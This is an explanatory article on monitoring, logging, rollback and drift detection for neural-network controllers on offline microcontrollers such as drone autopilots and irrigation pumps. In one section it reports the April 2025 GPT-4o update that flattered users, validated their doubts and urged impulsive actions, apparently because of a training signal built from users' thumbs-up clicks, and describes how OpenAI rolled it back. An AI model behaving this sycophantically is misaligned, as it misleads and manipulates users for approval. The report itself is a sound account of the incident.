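# Learned controllers on offline microcontrollers: monitoring, rollback and incident reporting without a connection

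## What an offline learned controller is, and what cloud developers do that it cannot

A learned controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands for a motor, a valve or some other actuator. Engineers train it instead of writing its rules by hand, and it is usually a small neural network. Many such networks now run on microcontrollers, single-chip computers with a few kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory. A microcontroller usually runs one fixed program for as long as it has power. Engineers call machine learning on these chips TinyML.

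Some of these devices have no network connection, or only an occasional one. A pump may stand in a field without mobile coverage, a drone may fly beyond radio range, and a satellite may be in contact only while it passes over a ground station. The controller still works, because its program, sensors and weights (the numbers set by training) are all on board. A company that serves a model from its own data centre can monitor the model, notice a fault, restore an older version and tell the public, sometimes within a week. When nobody can reach the device, its maker must find another way to do each of these things or leave it undone.

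### The control loop and the chip

A controller works in a loop. It reads its sensors, computes a command, sends the command to the actuator, and starts again at the next tick of a clock. Engineers give the speed of the loop in hertz (Hz), the number of passes per second, so a 100 Hz loop has 10 milliseconds for each pass. In symbols, at step t the controller takes the readings o_t and computes the command

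a_t = π_θ(o_t),

where π is the controller's function, which roboticists call the policy, and θ stands for its weights. Training searches for a θ that makes the machine behave well. After installation θ normally stays fixed.

Each command a controller sends affects its next sensor reading. If it speeds up a pump, the pressure rises, and the controller computes its next command from the higher pressure. Mistakes also affect later readings, so a drone that tilts a little too far has a new speed and a new tilt to correct a few milliseconds later. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and disregard it, but a motor carries out a bad command immediately. No remote operator could check commands at this pace, even over a perfect link. A connection is useful for slower work, such as discovering over hours or months that a controller has a fault, and replacing it.

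The chip has two kinds of memory. Flash memory holds the program and the weights, and keeps them without power. Working memory (RAM) holds the values used in the current computation and loses them when the power goes off. The STM32H743, a typical chip for a drone's flight controller, has 2 MB of flash and 1 MB of RAM, and the rest of the autopilot uses most of both.

### From the simulator to flash memory

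Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) describe one way to get a network onto such a chip in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*. They weighed a 1.2 kg quadrotor, estimated its inertia from a computer model, measured its motor speeds in hover, and used these numbers to build a simulated copy. In the simulator they trained a network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The score here depended on position errors, speeds and abrupt changes of command. They used a script to convert the trained network into the format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library that runs neural networks on microcontrollers, and a standard Linux command to turn that file into an array of numbers in the C programming language. They then copied the array into the source code of PX4, an open-source autopilot, compiled it, and wrote the result into the flight controller's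 flash memory, a step called flashing.

The model is converted to C because many microcontrollers have no file system from which a program could load it, as PX4's *TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM)* explains. The weights therefore become part of the firmware, the program stored in flash memory. Changing even one weight requires building and flashing new firmware.

Larger networks need one more step, quantisation. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each. Quantisation stores each weight w as a small integer q, most often one of the 256 values that fit into 8 bits, together with a scale s and an offset z that many weights share:

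w ≈ s(q − z).

With s = 0.01 and z = 0, a weight of 0.537 becomes the integer 54, which stands for 0.54. The memory for the weights falls to a quarter. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a survey of operating models on small devices, cites networks that still work with weights of three, two or even one bit, and adds that low precision saves time or energy only where the hardware supports it. The quantised network is a slightly different function from the one that passed its tests in the simulator, so for safety the maker has to test again after the conversion.

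### Three systems from 2025 and 2026

The network that Hegre and colleagues flashed takes 15 numbers describing the drone's state, passes them through layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and outputs four motor commands. Its 3,236 weights take up about 13 kB at four bytes each, which is small enough to leave in floating point. It replaces the whole chain of hand-tuned controllers that normally turns a target position into a speed for each motor. The control loop runs 650 times a second, each time a new reading of the drone's rotation arrives. The network takes 93.4 microseconds and a complete pass through the loop takes 137.6, about 9 per cent of the time available. In the test flight the drone took off under the ordinary controller, switched to the network in mid-air, flew a square and switched back to land. The flight controller did all the control computation, but motion-capture cameras in the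 room supplied the drone's position.

PX4 shipped this flight mode in stable version 1.17 in 2026 and described it as "a research and bench-testing path, not a replacement for the production controller". The developers trained the bundled network for one airframe, the X500 V2, and PX4's *Neural Networks* recommends that owners of other vehicles train their own.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) tried to remove that restriction. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors of different weight, size and motor response, trained a separate teacher network for each, and then trained one small student network to imitate all the teachers without telling it which quadrotor it was flying. The student, which has 2,084 weights, flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg and used less than 10 per cent of the computing power of even the weakest of their chips. Training ran in steps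 of 10 milliseconds. PX4's developers have tested their version on real flight controllers with the gyroscope rate set to 400 Hz.

The student can do this because it carries a memory of 16 numbers, h, from one pass to the next:

(a_t, h_t) = π_θ(o_t, a_{t−1}, h_{t−1}).

The weights never change in flight, but h does, and it comes to encode what kind of drone the network is flying. Eschmann and colleagues could estimate the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from h with a linear formula (R² = 0.949). Anyone who later wants to reconstruct why such a controller gave a certain command therefore needs the sensor readings from that moment and either h or everything that went into h since the controller started.

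RAPTOR also has a PX4 module that reads the weights from an SD card, and PX4's *RAPTOR* describes how a developer can send a new file to the card over the drone's data link without flashing anything. The generic neural module has no such option, according to the comparison in PX4's *Neural Network Control*. This difference determines how much work it takes to replace a faulty controller.

*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Ou, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 56 g drone that uses a far larger network to steer around obstacles with an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness. The network has 1.12 million weights, which would take about 4.5 MB in floating point. After quantisation to 8 bits, the complete program takes 1.2 MB and runs on an STM32N6, a microcontroller with a built-in accelerator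 for neural networks. The network issues a turning rate and a forward speed 13.3 times a second, while a second microcontroller runs a conventional stabilising loop at 500 Hz and holds each command until the next one arrives. The drone reached its goal without touching anything in 14 of 17 flights through real obstacle courses.

In these experiments, Ou and colleagues tested quantisation directly. In a simulated sports hall full of visual texture, the 8-bit network succeeded in 19 of 30 runs and the original in 21 of 30, a difference too small to mean much at that sample size. They also took camera frames recorded in flight, replayed them through the installed program, and got the expected commands. This is a good check, but it only works if someone can get a recording off the device.

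These cases show that learned controllers on microcontrollers are feasible, but they are weak evidence that such controllers are current practice. A network that flies a machine fits into the memory and time budget of a cheap chip, and some policies are small enough to verify mathematically. A learned controller has also turned the small satellite InnoCube in orbit. But all of these are research systems, and PX4 labels both of its neural modules experimental. The cases are also weak evidence about long service. Eschmann and colleagues trained on five-second sequences and flew until the battery was empty, which took several minutes. They expect the policy to work for any length of flight, and that may be enough for a drone, but the maker of a machine that runs unattended for half a year would want to keep monitoring it.

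### The cloud cycle

Developers who serve models from the cloud keep monitoring them after release. They log what a model does, detect problems, decide what to do, change the model, and report what happened. In April 2025 OpenAI went through this whole cycle in just over a week, and published the dates.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they were sure that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation.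 On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

Logging took OpenAI no extra effort in this case because every conversation ran on computers it controlled, and every click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button came back over the same connection. Users did not have to report a problem or even know there was one.

Detecting the fault depended on observing many users at once, because a single flattering answer can be mistaken for politeness. Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The fault was identified only after release, within two days, through the connection to users. That connection had also helped to cause it. The update added a training signal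 built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal had probably favoured agreeable answers.

The connection mattered less for the decision to roll back. People at OpenAI made that decision, and they could do so on a Sunday because the evidence was in one place and an earlier version was ready to restore.

The largest difference from a device in a field is how OpenAI made the change. It first used a quick partial remedy and then a slower complete one. Neither required users to do anything, and there were 500 million of them a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company could also work in stages, restoring the old version for free users first and for paying users later the same day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) recounts. Once the servers had switched, no copy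 of the faulty version was still answering users.

Reporting came last, with a short statement on 29 April and a detailed account on 2 May. Publishing these took no special access to the model, but writing them did, because OpenAI needed its records to say when the fault began, when it ended and which version was responsible.

### What monitoring is meant to cover

The GPT-4o case concerns one kind of fault in one product. For a general account of what developers should watch after release, the most useful recent document is NIST AI 800-4, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define the post-deployment period as the time after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, whether continuous or not.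 They drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and sorted what they found into six categories:

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? |
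| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and directives? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

The document is mainly about generative AI, though Rao and colleagues note that its concepts are relevant to other machine learning. Its categories still apply to a learned controller, but with different emphasis. Functionality becomes a physical question, such as whether the pump holds its pressure. Operational monitoring focuses on batteries, sensors and the chip. Human factors narrow to questions such as whether a farmer can tell from the outside that the controller has failed.

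The reasons for monitoring also differ. Rao and colleagues argue that tests before release fall short partly because AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to different behaviour. This hardly applies to a small fixed network, which returns the same command for the same readings and internal state. Their other main reason is that controlled tests cannot reproduce the conditions of real use, which is a bigger problem for the small device than for a chatbot. The device operates for years with dust, frost, worn bearings and ageing sensors, and the resulting drift (a change, after deployment, in the data a controller receives or in how the machine responds) may never have occurred in the simulator.

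Monitoring is far from a solved problem even with a connection. Rao and colleagues found that best practices and validated methods are only beginning to form, and that practitioners have trouble detecting drift and keeping logs across many machines. According to *TinyMLOps*, observing a model is fairly simple in the cloud because all inputs arrive at one place anyway, but it becomes hard once the model moves onto the device, where keeping data local is often a selling point. The survey's possible remedies include storing simple statistics on the device and sending them when it next has WiFi. This is sensible for a phone or a watch, but it doesn't help a machine that will never have WiFi access.

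### Four grades of reachability

The word "offline" is thus too coarse. Devices fall into four grades, according to when the maker can read their data and when it can change their software.

| Grade | When the maker can read or change the device | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously connected | At any time, within seconds or minutes | A model in a data centre |
| Intermittently connected | At some times only, without anyone travelling to the device | A satellite during ground passes |
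| Service-only | When a person physically connects to it | A farm machine with a diagnostic port |
| Unreachable | Never, once it has left the maker | A sealed device without a port |

The grade describes what the maker can do to a particular copy, regardless of the machine's internet connection. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and, as NIST notes, made the weights public. If somebody downloads them and runs the model on an office computer that is online all day, Z.ai cannot see what the copy does or take it back. It can publish a corrected version, which the owner may install or may never hear of. This copy is therefore unreachable for monitoring and withdrawal.

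Some devices can receive but not send, such as a pump with a cheap radio receiver for broadcast messages. The maker can order every pump to stop within the hour, but no pump can confirm that it got the order, and the maker learns nothing about how any of them behaved before it. Such a device is intermittently connected for changes but service-only for reading, so it needs a separate grade for each direction. A maker who can change a device but not read it has to act on evidence from somewhere else.

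A drone in flight may have a radio link to the ground, but PX4's developers found it unreliable to send target positions to the RAPTOR module over such a link, even with WiFi. When no new target has arrived for 200 milliseconds, the module uses the drone's current position as its target. Although a link with gaps like these is useless for steering, it is adequate for fetching a log file after landing. The drone counts as intermittently connected because its maker's work can wait until after the flight.

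A device's grade can also change during its life. If a mobile operator shuts down the network that a pump's modem relies on, the pump becomes service-only. If the maker then goes out of business and nobody else has the software, the pump becomes unreachable, even though it still has its port.

### Ten thousand pumps

To put numbers on this, suppose a company has sold 10,000 irrigation pumps to farms without usable mobile coverage. Each pump has a microcontroller that reads water pressure, flow, motor current and the water level in the well, and sets the motor's speed. The learned controller is a quantised network of about 3,000 weights, which takes up about 3 kB and runs in a 100 Hz loop. The microcontroller has 256 kB of flash left for logs. A technician visits each pump every six months with a laptop and can copy the logs and install new software. The pumps are service-only, and their safe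 state is a stopped motor, which causes no harm at least until the crops begin to dry out. If the controller instead runs the motor too fast or when it should be stopped, it can burst a pipe, flood a field, or run the pump dry and destroy it.

If the scheduled visits are spread evenly over the year, there are about 55 a day. Suppose that the company releases a new version of the controller that runs the motor too fast when the water in the well is low. Like the GPT-4o update, it has passed its tests, which did not cover the fault. About 55 pumps receive it on the first day. This is a more gradual start than OpenAI's, whose update reached all its users in two days. A cautious developer would want to begin with a small group like this and see how the new version performs.

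Unless a farmer telephones, though, the company learns nothing until a technician reads the log of the first of those 55 pumps at its next visit, six months later. By then the technicians have installed the new version on nearly every pump in the fleet. Restoring the old version everywhere takes another six months even if they start at once, so the last repair comes a year after the first installation, provided the first logs contain enough to reveal the fault. OpenAI, by comparison, had the earlier version of GPT-4o back in service about four days after the faulty one finished rolling out. Between visits, a pump runs its control loop about 1.6 billion times and has 256 kB of storage to record them.

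## Logging: what an isolated device can remember

A log is a stored, chronological record of what a device sensed, computed and did. It doesn't compare that behaviour with an expectation, as monitoring does. Unlike an incident report, it reaches nobody until someone collects it, so a pump can hold a complete record of its own failure for months while its maker believes the pump is working. On a service-only pump, the whole log has to fit on the chip and last until a technician arrives.

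### Filling 256 kilobytes

Suppose that each of the 10,000 irrigation pumps writes a 32-byte record on every pass of its control loop. The four sensor readings take up 16 bytes and the motor command 4. The other 12 hold a running number, the software version, some status flags and a checksum. At 100 records a second, the 256 kB of log memory (262,144 bytes) is full after

262,144 / (32 × 100) ≈ 82 seconds.

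The pump can then overwrite its oldest records, using what is called a ring buffer. A technician who arrives after six months finds records of only the last minute or so that the pump ran. These are useful if the pump stopped for good when the fault occurred, but nearly worthless if it kept running.

Continuous writing also wears out the memory. A microcontroller has to erase a block of flash before rewriting it, and each erasure slightly damages the memory cells. If the flash survives 10,000 erasures, the pump can write through the whole ring 10,000 times, which takes about nine and a half days.

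A rating of 10,000 cycles is realistic, but ratings vary from chip to chip. In *How many flash erase cycles in STM32H743*, GS1 (2018) asked the manufacturer's user forum about a chip common in drones, and another user quoted the datasheet's figure of 10,000. Microchip's *37.18 NVM Block (Flash, Data Flash and NVM Configuration Rows) Electrical Specifications* guarantees only 1,000 cycles for ordinary flash, which the pump would use up in under 23 hours. STMicroelectronics' *STM32H543xx* (2026), the datasheet of a current microcontroller with 1 MB of flash, rates up to 96 kB of that flash for 100,000 cycles. Continuous writing would take about 36 days to wear out that area, but the smaller ring would hold only 31 seconds of data.

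A memory card would remove much of the difficulty. Half a year of complete records takes up about 50 GB and fits on a 64 GB card. Copying them through the USB port of a chip like the STM32H543 would take more than nine hours, so the technician would swap the card instead. For a pump with a dry housing and mains power, a card may well be the best choice. But a sealed implant has no slot for one, and a controller that works from camera images may take in far more than 3,200 bytes a second, so the makers of such devices have to select what to store.

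### Summaries and triggers

The cheapest selection is a running summary. The pump tracks the minimum, mean and maximum of each quantity and stores them once an hour. It can update the mean without keeping any earlier readings:

m_n = m_{n−1} + (x_n − m_{n−1}) / n,

where x_n is the nth reading of the hour and m_n the mean so far. Three values for each of the four sensors and the motor speed, at two bytes a value, take 30 bytes, and the number of the hour takes two more. One 32-byte record then stands for 360,000 passes through the loop, the memory lasts 341 days, and wear no longer matters.

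A summary doesn't preserve the order of events or show which ones happened together. For example, the faulty controller version runs the motor too fast when the water in the well is low, so its hourly record shows a high maximum speed and a low minimum water level. A healthy pump leaves the same record if it runs fast early in the hour and the water is low only near the end. Counting the seconds when the speed is above a set limit and the water is below a set level would distinguish the two cases, but an engineer who thought to add that counter would probably have tested for the fault already.

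Triggered capture keeps the full detail around selected moments. The pump writes every record to a ring buffer in RAM, which does not wear out as flash does. When a trigger occurs, such as the pressure passing a limit, the pump records for a few more seconds and then copies the buffer to flash. Fifteen seconds of records take 48,000 bytes, so the log can hold five events with little space left over. If the company also wants hourly summaries for the half year between visits, the log can hold two events.

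The company can reconstruct a decision exactly from a capture like this by feeding the recorded readings to a copy of the network and comparing the commands. For the RAPTOR drone policy, each capture would also need to include the 16 numbers in the network's internal memory at the start of the capture, which would add 64 bytes.

The engineers have to choose the trigger before anyone knows which faults matter. A pressure limit captures nothing if the fault damages the motor at normal pressure. If the limit is lower, closing valves may trigger it often enough to fill all five places in the first week. The pump must then either keep the first five events and miss the rest of the half year, or keep the newest five and lose the early ones. Reservoir sampling instead gives every event the same chance of being there when the technician comes. Once the five places are full, the pump keeps the nth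 event with probability 5/n and overwrites one of the five at random. Among 500 events, however, the one serious event has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of being kept as any other.

Some simple additions can reduce the harm from a bad trigger. The pump can count every event, including those it does not keep, and capture data at a few random times without any trigger. It can also have a button for the farmer to press when something sounds wrong. The technician can install a better trigger at each visit, but the company then waits six months to find out what it catches.

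### Twenty seconds before a crash

Carmakers have long used triggered capture. An event data recorder, usually part of the unit that fires the air bags, saves a short stretch of driving data when a car crashes. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimates that 99.5 per cent of model year 2021 light vehicles have one that meets its standard. The rule does not require carmakers to fit a recorder, but it sets the minimum data that a fitted one must record.

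From 2006 that minimum was five seconds of data before the crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA had first proposed eight seconds but settled on five, partly because it feared overloading the processor. In 2015 Congress ordered a study of how many seconds of data investigators need. Researchers at Virginia Tech examined recorder data from real crashes and found that five seconds missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of crashes at intersections and 88 per cent of those in which a car left the road. Using data from cars fitted with instruments to study everyday driving, they also found that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90 per cent of cases. The sampling rate was also too low, because a driver can press and release the brake between two samples half a second apart.

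The 2024 rule therefore requires 20 seconds of data at ten samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the current version, keeps those figures but delays compliance after industry objections. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have later deadlines.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, argued that the study measured how long drivers' actions last and did not show that longer recordings would help investigators explain more crashes. General Motors already recorded eight seconds and considered that more than sufficient. NHTSA could not quantify the safety benefit of recording for longer. The study is still good evidence that the old recording window often missed the start of drivers' actions, and lengthening it is cheap. NHTSA estimates the cost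 at between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder.

It takes little memory because cars record little data. Seven one-byte values recorded 201 times take about 1.4 kB, while the pump's 15-second capture takes 48 kB. If the pump saved ten records a second in its captures instead of 100, it would have room for 54 events. The company would then be unable to detect motor oscillations faster than five per second, which a badly trained controller might cause.

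Almost every new car has a recorder, but it may miss some crashes because it saves data only when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an air bag or similar restraint fires. A car that hits a pedestrian may not slow down that abruptly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation suggested that automatic emergency braking should also start a recording, but NHTSA considered this outside the scope of the rule. A broad trigger can be useful in unexpected ways. When drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, NHTSA used recorder data from 2010 onwards to help find the cause of each crash, because the recorders had saved data from before the impact regardless of the cause.

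The log for a learned controller also needs to record which controller was in charge, something these recorders were not designed around. For automated cars, an engineering standard specifies a separate device that stores a time-stamped flag whenever control passes between human and machine. This information also matters in crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise. NHTSA declined to adopt the standard in its 2026 rule. On the pump, a status flag can show whether the network or a simpler backup set the motor's speed.

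### Wrong clocks, power cuts and wrecks

A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about five and a quarter minutes in six months. This doesn't affect the order of entries within one log, because they are numbered in sequence. The drift matters when the company compares the log with a farmer's account of when the pipe burst, or with the log of a neighbouring pump whose clock drifted the other way. The technician can note the difference between the pump's clock and the laptop's, and the company can spread the correction evenly over the half year. This works if the clock ran at a steady rate and never stopped. A small battery can keep the clock running through power cuts, and the pump should log every restart in case the battery fails too.

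A power cut in the middle of a write leaves a partial record, which the software that reads the log can detect by its checksum and skip. Triggered capture is more vulnerable because the detailed data is still in RAM, and the fault that triggered the capture may also have cut the power. The flash in Microchip's specification takes up to 150 microseconds to write one four-byte word. At that rate, a 15-second capture takes up to 1.8 seconds to save, and the pump must have enough stored energy to finish.

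Car recorders carry capacitors for this purpose. NHTSA at first expected the longer recordings to need no extra backup power. Suppliers replied that more data takes longer to write and may require larger capacitors, which may in turn change the circuit board and its housing. NHTSA accepted this possibility. One 2007 Ford model could store more than 20 seconds of data in its engine computer, but the computer had no power reserve and did not meet the rule's crash-survival requirements. Ford later switched to a recorder that met them and held five seconds of data.

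The data in US car recorders has to survive standard frontal and side crash tests. A pump maker can protect a log by storing it in a separate sealed chip, but a drone that sinks at sea takes its log with it, however well protected. The logs a company collects therefore come mostly from devices that survived, and a count based on logs alone will underestimate the faults that destroy devices.

### Making changes to a log visible

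People may also alter a log deliberately. A farmer who has bypassed a safety cut-out may do so to get a free replacement, and a manufacturer may do so to hide a fault before a court or regulator asks for records it was legally required to keep. An ordinary checksum does not reveal these changes, because anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum for it.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a method in which the key changes after every entry. It uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a short number and which nobody can practically run backwards. It also uses a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The maker installs a secret starting key A_0 in the device and keeps a copy. Leaving aside the encryption in the full scheme, the device does the following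 for each entry D_j:

Y_j = H(Y_{j−1}, D_j)

Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)

A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

The device stores the log entry D_j, the hash Y_j and the authentication code Z_j, and erases the key A_j. Each Y depends on all the entries before it, so changing an old entry alters every later Y. Each Z shows that the writer had the right key at that point. When the technician brings back the log, the company computes all the keys from A_0 and checks the whole chain.

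An intruder who takes over the pump after entry 3,000 finds only the key for entry 3,001. The earlier keys are gone, so any change to the first 3,000 entries will fail the check. From then on the intruder can write anything with valid keys, and Schneier and Kelsey stress that no security measure can prevent this. Cryptography cannot stop anyone from erasing the log either, and it can reveal the gap only when the device is next in contact with a trusted machine. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, still has the same limit.

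*A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, describes a gap in the method. An attacker who deletes only the newest entries leaves a shorter log that passes every check. If the pump has regular visits, the technician can detect this with the closing entry from Schneier and Kelsey's own scheme, which the pump writes at the start of the visit. If someone has deleted the last hundred entries, a closing entry that fits the shortened log would need a key the pump erased a hundred entries ago, so the check fails. Hourly summaries also help, because the company knows how many to expect.

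The protection takes up a lot of memory. Ma and Tsudik put the minimum at 64 bytes per entry, twice the size of the pump's record. Adding that to every hourly summary would fill the memory in 114 days instead of 341, before the next visit. If the pump sealed each day's 24 summaries together, the memory would last 315 days, but an intruder could change the current day's entries unnoticed. Ma and Tsudik prefer to merge all the codes into one for the whole log, which saves space, but one record damaged by a power cut would then make the entire log fail the check. *Accountability of Things* (2023) reports that researchers later found an aggregate-signature scheme of this type insecure.

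Another approach combines the hashes of all entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, needed only 14 hashes to verify one entry among 10,000. The root must be stored where an attacker cannot change it, such as on a remote server or in a secure chip, and an offline pump can use only the chip. They also ran their tests on a workstation, using up to 5 MB of memory, far more than the pump has. *EmLog* (2017) put the logging software in a protected area of the processor and left low-end microcontrollers for later work. The STM32H543 now offers such an area, along with tamper detection, so a manufacturer can at least make the takeover itself harder.

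In a dispute, the farmer also has reason to doubt the log because the company holds A_0, so it can compute every key and could write a false log that passes every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* raises a similar objection to Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks require trust in Amazon even when Amazon is a party to the dispute. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that a person could read a hash, shortened to 20 digits, over the telephone when a log begins. The farmer could use a similar method. If the pump displayed its latest Y at each visit and the farmer wrote it down, the company could not later rewrite the earlier entries without a mismatch. The farmer's note would still not prove that the entries were true, because the pump would also seal false readings from a pressure sensor that had drifted or that someone had wired to a fixed voltage.

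## Monitoring and adapting on the device itself

On a pump with the faulty controller version, the sensor would within seconds measure pressure rising above its target, but the company would only read about it six months later. The pump can react at once if it has a runtime monitor, which is code on the device that checks the controller's inputs, outputs or effects while it runs. Some researchers go further and let the device correct its own model, which replaces the retraining that a cloud developer does with collected data. Monitoring is easier than self-correction because it needs very little memory, and most of the work is keeping false alarms rare.

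### Four kinds of check

A monitor on the pump can check four things, and only some of the checks depend on knowing the right answer.

| Check | What the monitor compares | Does it need the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware health | Supply voltage, a checksum of the program, the network's output for a stored test input | Only for the test input, where the company knows it |
| Input drift | Recent sensor readings with those from training or the first weeks of use | No |
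| Control performance | Measured pressure with target pressure | Yes, and the target provides it |
| Physical limit | Pressure, motor current and water level with fixed limits | No |

A fixed network always returns the same command for the same readings, so a stored test input can reveal hardware failures. Engineers save one set of readings and the command the network gave for them in the laboratory, and the pump repeats the calculation once an hour. If the result differs, the memory or the processor has failed. The test can't detect the fault in this case, because the network was already faulty when the company installed it and the chip still computes the same function.

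*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, divides drift detection methods into those that measure errors, which need the correct answers, and those that compare data distributions, which don't. Methods that compare distributions, including checks on input drift, may flag a shift that has no effect on performance. For example, if a farmer plants a new crop and starts to irrigate at night, the pump's readings change a great deal, but the controller may still work well.

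A learned controller can measure its own performance in the field, which most other TinyML systems cannot do. A camera that identifies insects, for example, cannot check whether it named one correctly. The pump controller can compute the difference between the target pressure and the sensor reading on every pass through the loop. If the target is 3 bar and the sensor reads 3.4, the error is 0.4 bar. This error doesn't show what the motor speed should have been, and it can have causes outside the controller, such as a closed valve. But it measures what the farmer cares about, and nobody has to label data.

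This advantage depends on the sensor. If the pressure sensor reads 0.5 bar too low, the controller speeds up the motor until the reading is 3 bar. The measured tracking error is then zero, but the real pressure is 3.5 bar. The limit check uses the same sensor, so a 6 bar limit triggers only when the real pressure reaches 6.5 bar. To detect this error, the monitor needs a second source of information. A healthy pump produces a predictable pressure at a given speed and flow, so the monitor can compute the expected pressure and compare it with the reading. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but a worn impeller (the rotating part that moves the water) and a sensor that reads low can produce much the same mismatch.

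### A drift detector step by step

A single large error is easy to spot, but a small, persistent one is harder because each reading looks normal on its own. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small deviations until their total is large enough to notice. The Page-Hinkley test is closely related.

Let x_n be the tracking error at check n. The company measures the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of this error while the pump is working normally. The monitor starts with S_0 = 0 and computes

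S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + (x_n − μ)/σ − k).

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector keeps a running sum, S_n, of deviations from normal. At each check, it measures the deviation in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance k, and adds the result to the sum. If the sum falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero. If the sum exceeds a threshold h, the detector raises an alarm. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. Starting from zero, deviations of 0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 then give sums of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. In normal operation, the subtraction lowers the sum by 0.5 per check on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum rises by 0.5 per check on average until it exceeds h.

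The running sum takes four bytes of RAM and the four constants take 16 bytes of flash. A second sum for downward shifts takes four more bytes of RAM. This is unusually little memory for a detector. *QUTE* (2024), a proposal for monitoring TinyML models, points out that many earlier detectors either work directly on the input data and need a great deal of memory, or need true labels. CUSUM needs so little memory because it follows the mean of one quantity. If the controller makes the pressure swing evenly above and below the target, the mean error stays at zero and the detector doesn't react. A second detector that receives the squared error would catch the swings.

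The threshold h determines how often the detector raises a false alarm. Engineers use the average run length, which Kar, Mehrotra and Varshney (2009), in *Approximation of Average Run Length of Moving Sum Algorithms Using Multivariate Probabilities*, define as the expected interval between false positives. For k = 0.5 and independent, normally distributed errors, a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives

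checks between false alarms ≈ 2(e^b − b − 1)

checks needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation ≈ 2(e^(−b) + b − 1)

with b = h + 1.166. A common textbook setting is h = 5. It detects the shift after about 10 checks and gives a false alarm every 938 checks, which may suit a factory that inspects one part an hour. At 100 checks a second, it means a false alarm every nine seconds.

### False alarms at 100 checks a second

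A loop at 100 Hz makes 8.64 million passes a day. If the monitor compares each reading with a fixed threshold and is wrong only once in a million checks, the pump still has about nine false alarms a day. For fewer than one in the six months between visits, the rate has to be below

1 / (8.64 million × 182.5) ≈ 6 in 10 billion,

provided the checks are independent. If the readings followed a normal distribution exactly, the company could reach this rate by moving the threshold from 4.9 to 6.2 standard deviations. Real readings rarely follow the curve that far out, and measuring such a rate directly takes a long time. To be 95 per cent sure of it, the company would need about 18 months of operation on a healthy pump without a single false alarm. Even then, a fleet of 10,000 pumps would produce about 55 false alarms a day. If each one stops a motor or switches to a backup controller, farmers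 will soon look for a way to disable the monitor.

CUSUM handles this much better than a simple threshold. Raising h to about 19.3 lengthens the interval between false alarms from nine seconds to six months, while the time needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation grows from 10 checks to 39, or 0.4 seconds. This is because the interval grows exponentially with h, but the delay grows only linearly. A simple threshold at 6.2 standard deviations would take about a day to detect the same shift.

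These figures assume independence, and readings taken 10 milliseconds apart are far from independent. The water pressure in a pipe hardly changes in that time. With a simple threshold, correlation makes false alarms come in bursts, so nine in a day may be a single episode that lasts for nine readings. It is more damaging to CUSUM, because a chance deviation that lasts a second adds up over 100 checks just as a real shift would. If φ is the correlation between one reading and the next, and it fades steadily with distance, a long series of n readings contains about as much information about the mean as

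n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.99, the pump gets the equivalent of one independent reading every two seconds.

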